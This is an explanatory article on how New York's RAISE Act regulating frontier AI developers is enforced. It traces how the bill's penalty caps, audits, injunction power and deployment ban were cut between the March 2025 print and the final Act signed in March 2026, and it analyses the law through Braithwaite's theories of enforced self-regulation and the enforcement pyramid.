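# How New York's RAISE Act Is Enforced and How Its Penalties Were Reduced

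## What does the RAISE Act ask of AI developers, and what does it mean to escalate enforcement?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law that regulates the companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence models. It requires them to publish how they manage the most serious risks, follow what they have published, and tell the state when something goes badly wrong. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text (the June 2025 bill) in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and she signed the rewritten version (the final Act) in March 2026. At the first signing, Berman and Oberfield (2025) reported in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that Hochul had gotten the maximum penalties reduced from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones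 to $1 million and $3 million. The final Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and nobody has yet enforced it, so any account of how it works is an interpretation of its text.

### Whom the final Act covers

Who has to comply depends on two thresholds. A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In the text the New York State Senate publishes as S8828, the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The definition also refers to computing the developer itself has used or intends to use. On a plain reading, a company can become a frontier developer on the day a training run starts, and a company that lightly adapts someone else's model does not become one.

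A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a small laboratory in a high-revenue corporate group counts as large. The Act applies wherever a developer is headquartered, as long as the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Accredited New York colleges and universities are exempt for their academic research. When the June 2025 bill passed, MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the developers it was aimed at, and they are also the obvious candidates under the final Act.

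Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, and must report a critical safety incident (one of four kinds of event that the Act defines) to the state within 72 hours. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, its own protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large frontier developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally, file a disclosure statement on their identity, ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The filings go to a new body in the state's Department of Financial Services.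 National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) identifies this body as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT Office.

### Why a governor signs a text she wants changed

New York's constitution does not let a governor edit an ordinary bill. Under article IV, section 7, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto*, she can sign a bill or return it with her objections, and two thirds of the members elected to each house can then override her veto. She can strike out single items only in bills that appropriate money. A governor who supports only part of a bill can get it changed through a *chapter amendment*. She signs the bill as it stands and issues a memo on the changes she has agreed with the sponsors and the leaders of both houses. In the next session, the legislature passes a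 second bill that makes those changes, and she signs that too.

For more than a century, the legislature had another way to change a bill it had already passed. It would ask the governor to return the bill, and could then alter it to suit him. It made 2,131 such requests between 1932 and 1980. In 1993 the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, held the practice unconstitutional. Judge Bellacosa wrote for the court that the constitution did not provide for it, and that it let a governor use the threat of a veto to effectively amend bills in a process only insiders could follow. He mentioned chapter amendments as a legitimate way to correct "mere technical oversights or errors".

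Chapter amendments have since come to do much more than correct technical errors. Bragg and Mellins (2024), in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, counted roughly one chapter amendment for every seven bills sent to Hochul, twice her predecessor's rate. Some changed central parts of a bill. For example, her office negotiated the removal of the public database from a bill meant to reveal the owners of limited liability companies. Much of Bellacosa's complaint about private bargaining under threat of a veto applies equally to this use of chapter amendments. The difference is that both houses eventually pass the changes as a bill that anyone can read.

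Both sides have reasons to accept the deal. The governor avoids the headlines that come with vetoing a popular bill, and the sponsors get a law with their name on it, even if much of its substance has changed. Brad Hoylman-Sigal, a state senator who had sponsored several such bills, told Bragg and Mellins that he preferred this to a veto because a sponsor can come back later for the rest. Legislators who hold out risk a veto. The legislature twice balked at Hochul's amendments to the Grieving Families Act, and she twice vetoed it. Democrats had enough votes to override her but, as of January 2024, had never done so. City & State (2021) reported that legislators do sometimes resist when they suspect that the veto threat is a bluff, particularly if the bill has strong public support.

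No law requires the legislature to keep its side of the agreement. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide by a government reform group, describes the agreement as a handshake, and MultiState adds that no legislature has dared to find out what would happen if it broke one. The governor gives up her veto in exchange for a promise, since the bill she has signed is the law until she signs the second one. The legislature presumably keeps the promise because the same people have to bargain over hundreds of other bills the next year.

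The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which had higher penalties, seems to have been in force for about a week before Hochul signed its replacement. It was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which works out to 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement did more than the word "amendment" suggests, because it repealed the earlier text and put a new article in its place.

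### Rules that a firm writes and the state enforces

Under the duty to follow a frontier AI framework, the developer writes the rules and the state can penalise it for breaking them, whereas most safety laws tell a firm what to do. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite named and designed this arrangement in 1982. His paper *Enforced Self-Regulation* started from the observation that governments cannot afford enough inspectors. An association of American securities dealers inspected 45 per cent of its members in 1968, while the federal regulator inspected 5.5 per cent of non-members in 1969.

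Company inspectors also tend to see more than government inspectors. At an Australian drug plant that Braithwaite visited, three inspectors from the parent company came unannounced twice a year and usually stayed for over a week. The health department sent one person for one day a year, and the staff knew the date in advance.

A firm that is better able to police itself may still not want to, and Braithwaite regarded this as the basic weakness of voluntary schemes. They stop violations that cost the company money and a few others, and the company commonly ignores advice that would cost it something. His remedy keeps the company's knowledge and adds compulsion, in this order:

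1. The government compels each company to write rules fitted to its own circumstances.
2. A public agency approves the rules or, if they are too lax, sends them back. Citizens' groups can comment, and no rule may fall below minimum standards set by the legislature.
3. The company pays for an internal compliance group, independent of management, which does most of the inspecting. Government inspectors check that the group is independent and tough.
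4. If management overrules the group, the compliance director has to tell the agency, and commits a crime by keeping quiet.
5. The state punishes breaches of the approved rules as breaches of law.

The final Act has the first and last steps of escalation, with civil penalties only, but mostly lacks the steps between them. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its internal governance. But no provision expressly lets the DIGIT Office reject a framework for being too weak, and the Act sets no minimum level of safety that a framework must meet. A developer can also loosen its own rules if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. A compliance officer does not have to report being overruled, and the law firm Davis Polk (2026) points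 out that the Act, unlike its Californian counterpart, has no whistleblower protections.

Penalizing developers for breaking their own promises makes precise, demanding promises riskier, so developers are tempted to make vague or weak ones. In Braithwaite's design, the approval step counters that temptation. The final Act relies instead on requiring detailed frameworks and on any embarrassment a developer faces for publishing a weak one.

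Braithwaite also borrowed a piece of economics, from Viscusi and Zeckhauser, that is useful for thinking about any penalty. Suppose that complying costs a firm *C*, that the chance of detection is *p*, and that detection would cost the firm *F*. A firm that looks only at money complies when

*C* < *p* × *F*.

If the state makes a standard stricter, *C* rises steeply while the right-hand side stays roughly the same. Firms that still comply perform better, but others stop complying and risk being caught, and past some point the overall result gets worse. Braithwaite used the argument to defend rules that differ from firm to firm. It also suggests that a state that wants firms to obey demanding rules has to increase either the chance of detection or the severity of the consequences.

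### The enforcement pyramid

Raising *F* for every firm would be harsh on those that make honest mistakes. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed raising it only for firms that keep refusing to comply. They drew the regulator's options as a pyramid, with mild measures at the base, where most cases should end, and severe ones at the top.

The familiar version has six levels. When a manufacturer fails to file a safety report, the regulator first tries persuasion. An official calls, explains the duty and agrees a date. If the firm misses that date, the regulator issues a formal warning that identifies the breach and the next step. The third level is a civil penalty, which is a fine without a conviction. The fourth is a criminal penalty, which may include prison for the individuals responsible. If that fails, the regulator suspends the firm's licence to trade until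 it fixes the problem, and finally revokes the licence permanently. A later essay, *Corporate Crime and Republican Criminological Praxis* (Braithwaite, 1995), describes the same sequence as moving from persuasion to deterrence to incapacitation. The top two levels apply only if the firm needs a licence, and the final Act requires a filing and a payment but does not create anything called a licence.

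The regulator also has to return to milder measures when the firm cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite called this strategy tit-for-tat and described it as "provokable but forgiving". A cynical firm can stall indefinitely if the regulator relies only on persuasion, but a regulator that always punishes loses the goodwill of firms that would have complied after a phone call.

Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that the more severe the sanction a regulator can ultimately impose, the more compliance it will get and the less often it will need to be severe. In their words, regulators can "speak more softly when they are perceived as carrying big sticks". For example, a hypothetical firm would have to spend $20 million to comply, but the heaviest sanction available is a single $5 million penalty. The firm can ignore the regulator's phone call, its warning and even the penalty, because complying would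 cost more. If the regulator could go further and make the firm lose a product worth $500 million, and the firm believed it would, each refusal would bring the firm closer to a loss it could not accept. The firm would then do best to comply at the first phone call, and the regulator might never have to use its heaviest sanction.

Escalation depends heavily on companies believing that the regulator will carry it out. A regulator with a drastic power but no intermediate measures is in a weak position, because no one expects it to close a company over a late report. Intermediate measures make the threat of escalation credible. Ayres and Braithwaite also conceded that friendly dealings between regulator and industry can lead to capture, where the agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. To address this, they proposed giving citizens' groups a part in the process. The final Act lets members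 of the public report incidents to the DIGIT Office, but it does not require the office to review those reports, and it gives private persons no right to sue.

### Who can act, how hard, and on what information

The theory suggests three questions about any such law, and one is who can act. A ladder of sanctions works best when one body, or several that cooperate closely, can move a case from one level to the next. In New York, the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, while the DIGIT Office receives the reports and can itself impose smaller penalties for failures involving the disclosure statement and the fee assessment.

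How forcefully officials act depends on the highest sanction in the statute and on whether they use it. Their use of large penalties can vary widely over time. Ayres and Braithwaite found that the American workplace safety agency imposed no penalties above $100,000 in Ronald Reagan's first term as president and fifty-seven in his second.

The information they act on, the *p* in the inequality above, also matters. A pharmaceutical executive told Braithwaite that his company instructed its officers to answer only the questions government inspectors asked, although its own compliance staff could question anyone about anything. Under the final Act, New York will get most of its information from documents that the developers write themselves.

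## What enforcement powers did the legislature pass in June 2025?

The RAISE Act went through three versions before the legislature voted on it. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) on 5 March, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the same text in the Senate on 27 March. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* traced the idea to SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

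New York legislators call each version of a bill a *print* and add a letter when they amend it. FastDemocracy's *S 6953* dates print A to 3 June, and Plural Policy's *S 6953* dates print B to 9 June. Both houses passed print B, the June 2025 bill, on 12 June. Between March and June, the bill kept its main duties and its injunctions but lost most of its provisions for outside checks on developers' compliance.

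### The March print

In March, the maximum penalty depended on how much computing a developer had used. For a first violation, the Attorney General could seek up to 5 per cent of the total compute cost of training the developer's frontier models, and for any later violation up to 15 per cent. *Compute cost* meant the price of that computing at average American cloud rates when training began, so a company that owned its chips used the same price list as one that rented them. If *T* is the total, the caps were

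0.05 × *T* for a first violation and 0.15 × *T* for a later one.

The bill covered only "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so the lowest possible caps were just above $5 million and $15 million. A developer with a total of $2 billion would have faced caps of $100 million and $300 million. The caps would also have risen with every new training run, without the legislature having to update them. One weakness was that developers reported *T* themselves, and a lower figure meant a lower maximum penalty, though the bill banned knowingly false statements in such filings.

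The bill also required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. The auditor could see unredacted documents and had to list any violations and assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The lead auditor had to sign the results. The developer had to publish the report, with redactions, and show the Attorney General the full version on request. The auditor's role resembles that of the internal compliance group in Braithwaite's design, except that the auditor came from outside the company. The audits would have raised *p*, the chance of detection in his inequality.

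Employees were the other source of information, and the March print barred a developer from silencing or retaliating against workers who warned the company or the Attorney General about a serious risk. Workers needed reasonable cause to believe the risk existed, but they did not have to show that the company had broken any law. The protection also covered contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. A developer that retaliated could owe each affected worker up to $10,000 per violation, and the worker could ask a court for a temporary order in the meantime.

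Two further clauses made penalties harder to avoid. A developer could not use customer contracts to shift its liability under the Act to users, and a court could make a developer's affiliates pay if the developer had arranged its corporate structure to escape liability.

### What the legislature removed before the vote

Print A replaced the percentages with fixed caps of $10 million and $30 million. The fixed caps match the percentage-based ones when *T* is $200 million, and are higher when *T* is below that and lower when it is above. For the developer with a total of $2 billion, the cap on a first violation fell from $100 million to $10 million. The governor's later reduction, from $10 million to $1 million, got far more attention, but for that developer both cuts were tenfold.

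Print A still had the audits and the employee section. The sponsors dropped both in print B, along with the clauses on contracts and affiliates.

| | March print | Print A, 3 June | Print B, 9 June (passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap for a first violation | 5% of total compute cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cap for a later violation | 15% of total compute cost | $30 million | $30 million |
| Injunctions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
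| Ban on deploying unreasonably risky models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee protections | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clauses on liability waivers and affiliates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | Homeland Security division | Both |

MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that the audits had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. Bores explained that his office believed New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the employee section. That may be right for ordinary employees, but it is less obvious for unpaid advisers. Gounardes is still pursuing audits through a later bill, S10373. Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits* lists the bill, which would require large developers to hire independent experts every year, as being in a Senate committee.

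Some smaller edits in print B would also have made violations harder to prove. Earlier prints required a developer to write its safety protocol in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer was following it. Print B dropped that requirement. It also required a closer link between a developer and harm done by someone else using its model. In March, the developer's activities had only to have made the harm substantially easier or more likely. In June, those activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable, and the developer had to have been able to prevent or reduce the harm by reasonable means.

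Several accounts of the bill missed these cuts. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed third-party audits among its requirements, and a June note in National Law Review (2025) advised developers to start identifying auditors, but print B requires no outside audit, only a yearly review by the developer itself. O'Donnell Solutions' *Monday Morning Memo* (2025) said the bill protected whistleblowers, but print B contains no such protections.

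### What the Attorney General could ask a court to do

According to PolicyRisk, the bill passed the Senate Rules Committee 20 to 0 and the full Senate 58 to 1, both on 12 June 2025. The Assembly passed it the same day, and Bloomberg Law's *New York Legislature Approves Sweeping AI Safety Measure* (2025) noted that it did so despite opposition from the tech industry.

Only the Attorney General could enforce the bill. Under the text published by the New York State Senate as S6953-B, she "may bring a civil action", so she could sue but not impose a fine herself. A judge would decide whether the developer had violated the law and how much it owed "based on severity of the violation", up to the $10 million or $30 million cap. The bill listed no factors for measuring severity.

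The bill also did not define a "subsequent" violation, and two readings seem plausible. Suppose the Attorney General sued a developer that had failed to publish its protocol and then failed to report an incident. She could argue that the second failure was a subsequent violation, for a maximum of $40 million in total. The developer could reply that a violation is subsequent only if a court has already found a first one, which would limit the total to $20 million.

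The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A company that earns enough from a violation can pay a fine and continue. If a model brought in $200 million a month, for example, a $10 million penalty would cost its developer about a day and a half of revenue. An injunction could require the developer to take the model off the market until it fixed the problem. If the developer ignored the order, it would be in contempt of court, and the judge could keep adding penalties until it obeyed.

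In the enforcement pyramid, the power to seek an injunction was the closest thing in the bill to suspending a licence. It was probably a bigger threat to a large developer than either penalty cap, though most press coverage was about the caps. But the bill allowed an injunction "for a violation", and a developer does not violate a ban on deployment until it deploys something. The Attorney General might therefore have had trouble stopping a dangerous release in advance, unless the developer had already violated some other duty.

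The attorney general could also ask for declaratory relief, in which a court rules on what the law requires without ordering anyone to do anything. That would have been useful for a law with so many untested terms, because the state could have settled what a duty meant without first seeking millions of dollars in penalties.

Private persons could not sue under the bill. Print B added one clause that made this explicit and another that let a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. But the bill left other laws untouched, so people injured with the help of a model could still have brought an ordinary negligence claim.

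### The duties behind the penalties

The penalties mattered because the bill banned large developers from deploying any frontier model that would pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". *Critical harm* meant killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or causing damage of $1 billion or more. The model had to contribute to that harm either through someone's creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it.

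A developer that sincerely believed its model was safe could have violated the ban if a court found the risk unreasonable. MultiState described the ban as applying to models that the developer itself determines to be too risky, but the text has no such condition. "Deploy" included a developer's own use of a model, apart from uses such as training and testing, so a company could have violated the ban by using a dangerous model in its own business, even if it never sold the model.

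Before deployment, the developer also had to implement a written safety and security protocol, the forerunner of the frontier AI framework, and "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. These duties were separate, so a developer that followed its own protocol perfectly could still be liable if the protocol was too weak to keep the risk reasonable. The safeguards duty was the kind of legislated minimum that Braithwaite had wanted, though a vague one. It also gave developers less reason to write an undemanding protocol, since following one was no defence.

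The state could see more of a developer's protocol than the public could, so that it could judge whether the safeguards were adequate. The developer could redact the published version to protect trade secrets, privacy, public safety or legally confidential information. If the state asked for the protocol, the developer could redact only what federal law required, even if other passages were commercially sensitive. The developer also had to keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model was deployed and for five years afterward.

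The clause on access mentioned only the protocol. Developers also had to keep records of their safety tests for the same period, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests, but the Attorney General would apparently have needed another legal power or a lawsuit to obtain those records. They would often have been better evidence than the protocol, because they would show what a company found and not just what it planned to do.

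### The Homeland Security division

The March print sent everything to the Attorney General. The June prints added the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, the state agency that prepares for terrorist attacks, natural disasters and other emergencies. This was sensible for incidents that might involve weapons or a loss of control, because a prosecutor's office is not set up to respond to emergencies.

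Under print A, only the division would have received protocols and incident reports automatically, and the Attorney General would have had to ask for them. Print B sent both documents to both offices. The change seems hurried, because the clause on access to protocols names the Attorney General twice. Developers had to report a safety incident (an event that had caused critical harm or showed an increased risk of it) within seventy-two hours.

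The division could read the documents but could not approve or reject a protocol, make rules or impose a fine. If it found a protocol alarming, its only step under the bill was to tell the Attorney General, who could also read the protocol. The bill provided little between a request for documents and a lawsuit. Officials could still contact a developer informally, but the bill did not create the formal warnings or small penalties that Ayres and Braithwaite put in the middle of their pyramid.

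### Did "unreasonable risk" give the Attorney General too much discretion?

The bill did not define "unreasonable". Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that this gave the Attorney General "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were acceptable. The legislature had set no metrics or probability thresholds, so Reason Foundation argued that officials would make policy that legislators should have made. It also quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic, an AI company that has supported regulation, calling some of the key definitions "overly broad/unclear".

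The commentary gets some of the bill's details wrong. It describes independent yearly reviews, which print B did not require, and fines of $5 million to $15 million, which look like the March percentages applied to a developer with $100 million in compute costs. It also predicts that agencies would refine the standard through rule-making, but print B gave no agency that power.

That last error matters for the objection itself, because the Attorney General could not have issued a binding definition of "unreasonable risk". She could only have argued for one in court, where a judge might have disagreed. This is much less formal discretion than the commentary describes. She would have had more in practice, because a company sued over whether its main product is too dangerous to sell has strong reasons to settle, and a settlement would reflect her view of the risk without a judge having ruled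 on it.

The sponsors mostly defended the bill on other grounds. In a statement that Reason Foundation quotes, Bores pointed out that many major companies had already promised to write safety plans, but no law required the plans to "be reasonable" or the companies to follow them. In New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes compared the bill to requiring seatbelts and airbags and called it a "reasonable, commonsense safeguard". These are good arguments for having a law, but a developer could not learn from them how much risk is too much. Regulators have specified what a seatbelt has to withstand, but nobody had written an equivalent standard for frontier models.

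A stronger defence is that courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness. Negligence law does not list every careless act, and such a list for AI would probably have been out of date within a year. But a judge in a negligence case can usually draw on earlier cases and settled practice in the trade. The first judge to apply the June 2025 bill would have had no earlier cases under it, and the evidence of normal practice would have come largely from the few companies the law was meant to restrain. The critics were right that developers could not have known in advance exactly what would count as unreasonable. A numerical threshold would have been clearer, but in 2025 no one had a reliable way to measure the probability that a given model would contribute to a hundred deaths.

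## What changed between passage and the final text, and why?

Both houses passed the bill in June 2025, but Hochul did not receive it until December. According to MultiState, New York legislators customarily wait to send the governor a bill until she asks for it, and she can leave a controversial one until the very end of the year. In 2023, for example, they passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June, and Hochul asked for it on 22 December and then vetoed it. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, adds that a governor has thirty days to act on a bill that reaches her outside the session, and that the RAISE Act would have died if Hochul had done nothing by the end of the year.

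### Lobbying and bargaining, June to December 2025

The custom gave opponents half a year to lobby one official, the governor, instead of two legislative houses. In November, CNBC reported that Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against AI regulation of this kind, would target Bores in his run for Congress. Andrews reports that the fund called the bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI leadership. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors claimed that tech lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent "millions" trying to kill or weaken the bill. The sponsors did not break down the figure, and they had an interest in making their opponents look powerful.

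Hochul's opening offer to the legislature copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to the bill he had vetoed in 2024, on 29 September 2025, so her offer probably dates from that autumn. She treated it as her best offer, but the sponsors refused to weaken their bill that much, and the talks stalled. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) relays a report that she threatened to veto the RAISE Act if she could not replace its text.

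The legislators then negotiated for terms stricter than California's text. Hochul's draft gave a developer fifteen days to report an incident and required a report only if the incident had definitely happened. The legislators restored the seventy-two-hour deadline and extended the duty to incidents that a developer reasonably believes have happened. They also secured a new state office to oversee the law. In the clause on frameworks, they changed "approaches" to "handles" and added "in detail".

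The penalties seem to have followed the same course. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* relays a report that Hochul wanted a flat maximum of $1 million, the same as California's. If that is right, the $3 million cap for later violations was a concession by the governor, even though it is a tenth of the cap the legislature had passed.

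### What Hochul signed on 19 December

On 19 December, Hochul signed the June 2025 bill as the legislature had passed it. It still had penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions, and the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models. She and the legislative leaders had agreed to replace all of this, but the changes were not yet law.

She explained herself in a memorandum, which BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) lists as Approval Memo 76. The bill, she wrote, would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she had agreed with the legislature on "certain clarifications". She named several:

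- developers would publish frameworks with standardized criteria;
- they would report critical safety incidents within seventy-two hours;
- a new office would receive the reports;
- a developer reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated company had modified could describe the limits of its own knowledge.

S8828, the bill that carried out the agreement, has no clause matching the last item, although a developer could presumably explain those limits in its report. Hochul did not mention the penalties, the injunctions or the ban in the passages of the memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine and by Berman and Oberfield.

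The governor's press release of the same day, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, did give penalties, with maximums of $1 million and $3 million "under the new law." Those figures came from a bill that nobody had yet introduced, and the law she had just signed had caps ten times as high. This confused some readers. Davis Wright Tremaine's alert combined the June bill's $100 million spending threshold with the new penalties and listed the yearly outside audit that the sponsors had dropped before the vote.

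The legislature carried out its side of the agreement over the next three months. These dates come mainly from BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026):

- **6 January 2026:** Bores introduces the chapter amendment in the Assembly as A9449, the date on the print in New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).
- **8 January:** Gounardes introduces the Senate version, S8828.
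- **28 January:** The Senate passes S8828.
- **25 February:** The Assembly substitutes S8828 for A9449.
- **11 March:** The Assembly passes S8828.
- **19 March:** The June 2025 bill reaches its own effective date.
- **20 March:** The legislature delivers S8828 to Hochul.
- **27 March:** Hochul signs S8828, which becomes chapter 96 of the laws of 2026.

PRIA's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models* lists a Senate vote of 58 to 1, the same as for the much tougher bill in June. Most senators evidently preferred either version to no law, or were unwilling to break the agreement.

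### Was the June text in force for eight days?

The June 2025 bill was probably formally in force from 19 to 26 March 2026. It was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, and only another law could change that date. Hochul had not signed one by 19 March, as the legislature did not deliver the amending bill, S8828, to her until 20 March.

S8828 did not close the gap retroactively. In the text published as New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), section 3 replaces the ninetieth-day rule with a fixed date of 1 January 2027, and section 5 makes that change effective "immediately", meaning when Hochul signed. No clause backdates the change to 19 March or cancels liability for anything a developer did in the meantime.

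Suppose that a large developer released a new frontier model on 23 March without publishing a safety protocol. On a plain reading, it violated the June text, and the Attorney General could have sued for up to $10 million. It is less clear whether she could still sue after 27 March, because S8828 neither preserves nor extinguishes such claims. The developer would point out that the governor and the legislature had agreed in December that these penalties should never apply. That would be a good reason for a judge to set a very low penalty, but a weaker reason to find that the developer had no duty.

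The drafting also leaves some doubt about whether the June text applies for the rest of 2026. Section 2 of S8828 repeals that text, but section 5 delays the repeal until the 2025 law takes effect, which is now 1 January 2027. The natural reading is that Hochul's signature on 27 March suspended the June text, which will take effect and be repealed at the same moment on that date. Someone reading the law very literally could argue that the start of a law can't be postponed once it has taken effect, and that the $10 million and $30 million penalties therefore apply until the end of December. A court would probably reject this argument because it would defeat the purpose of changing the date.

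Lawyers mostly ignored the March date. Cybersecurity Law Report interviewed several of them for *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* while the amendment was still in committee. Michael Atleson of DLA Piper doubted that anyone in the state government was "treating that date as real" and called the signed text an "interstitial placeholder". Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine said that most companies would not want to "go hard" on complying with a text that was likely to change. Atleson added, however, that developers would have to start preparing for the signed version if the amendment suddenly looked likely to fail.

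These were sensible predictions about how officials and companies would behave, but they don't show that the June text had no legal force. Berman and Oberfield, writing four days after the December signing, read the text literally and wrote that it would be enforceable in ninety days. Other commentary, including A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, gave the agreed date of January 2027. After Hochul signed the amendment, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and an alert by the law firm Wiley (2026) gave only the 2027 date and did not discuss the eight days.

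### The two texts side by side

In this table, "weakened" and "strengthened" describe the state's hold over developers, compared with the June 2025 bill.

| Item | June 2025 bill | Final Act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | Attorney General, through a lawsuit | Attorney General, through a lawsuit; DIGIT Office for the disclosure statement and fee assessment | Strengthened |
| Penalty caps | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for a later one | $1 million and $3 million | Weakened |
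| Injunction clause | Injunctive or declaratory relief | None | Weakened |
| Deployment ban | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | Weakened |
| Threshold for coverage | A model above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, or a costly distilled model; over $100 million spent in total | A model above 10^26 operations; over $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties | Weakened for low-revenue developers, strengthened for some others |
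| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General and Homeland Security division | DIGIT Office, which may pass them on | Weakened for the Attorney General |
| Reporting trigger | 72 hours; includes events that show an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours; most kinds of incident require actual injury or other harm | Weakened |
| Filing duty | None | Disclosure statement | New |
| Fees | None | Fee assessment | New |
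| Rulemaking | None | DIGIT Office | New |
| Effective date | Ninetieth day after becoming law, 19 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Weakened by delay |

The changes removed most of the state's power to punish or stop a dangerous release, and created an office that can collect information, charge for its costs and write rules. Atleson described the June bill's duties to install safeguards and hold back unsafe models as "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks. The final Act mainly keeps the duty to describe risks, although a large frontier developer must also follow its own framework.

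The removal of the injunction clause may matter as much as the lower penalty caps. Neither City & State's account of what the sponsors lost nor MultiState's comparison of the two texts mentions the removal, and nobody seems to have explained it publicly. The negotiators may never have debated it. If they started from California's text and argued over what to add, they would have left out any New York clause that nobody insisted on restoring.

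The change in coverage is harder to classify. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors and spent $400 million on training, but had only $50 million in revenue last year, would have been a large developer under the June bill, subject to all of its duties. Under the final Act, it would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it would not need a frontier AI framework or face the Attorney General's listed penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers. City & State noted that the spending test would also have reached companies in China and elsewhere that tend to have less revenue.

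But the new test also covers some companies that the old one missed. The June bill would not have covered a corporation with $10 billion in revenue that trains a model above 10^26 operations for $80 million, but under the final Act that corporation has the full set of duties. This should happen more often as computing gets cheaper. MultiState concluded that both versions cover the most advanced developers, which is surely right for the biggest American companies. It also noted that the final Act leaves out the separate category of distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

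The final Act kept the seventy-two-hour deadline for incident reports but narrowed the list of events that must be reported. The June bill required developers to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final Act's clause on stolen weights applies only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Borgia had objected that under the June wording even a very small increase in risk might be reportable. The final wording gives developers more certainty, but largely by letting them wait to report a theft until someone has been hurt.

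### Hochul's reasons and the industry's

Hochul's complaint about specificity reasonably explains one part of the rewriting. The June bill required developers to avoid "unreasonable risk" without defining it, while the final Act lists ten matters that a framework must cover. A company can check its framework against a list much more easily than it can predict what a judge will find unreasonable.

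The complaint does not explain the lower penalties. If anything, making the duties clearer removes one of the better arguments against large fines, which are hardest to defend when a company cannot know what the law requires. The findings that open S8828 call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" because some developers were not publishing enough, but they give no reason for reducing the caps or dropping the ban.

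Hochul's second public reason was consistency with California. In the press release, she described the law as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" at a time when the federal government was failing to act. This reason comes closer to explaining the penalties than her first, because she reportedly wanted California's flat maximum as well as its definitions.

The industry also argued for consistency, complaining that under a "patchwork" of state laws, a company operating nationally would have to satisfy fifty different ones. On the day of the signing, Tech:NYC (2025), an association of New York technology companies, welcomed the alignment with California as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". Andrews reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the final deal. OpenAI's Chris Lehane preferred a single federal standard, but called the combination of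 the two states' laws "a big step in the right direction".

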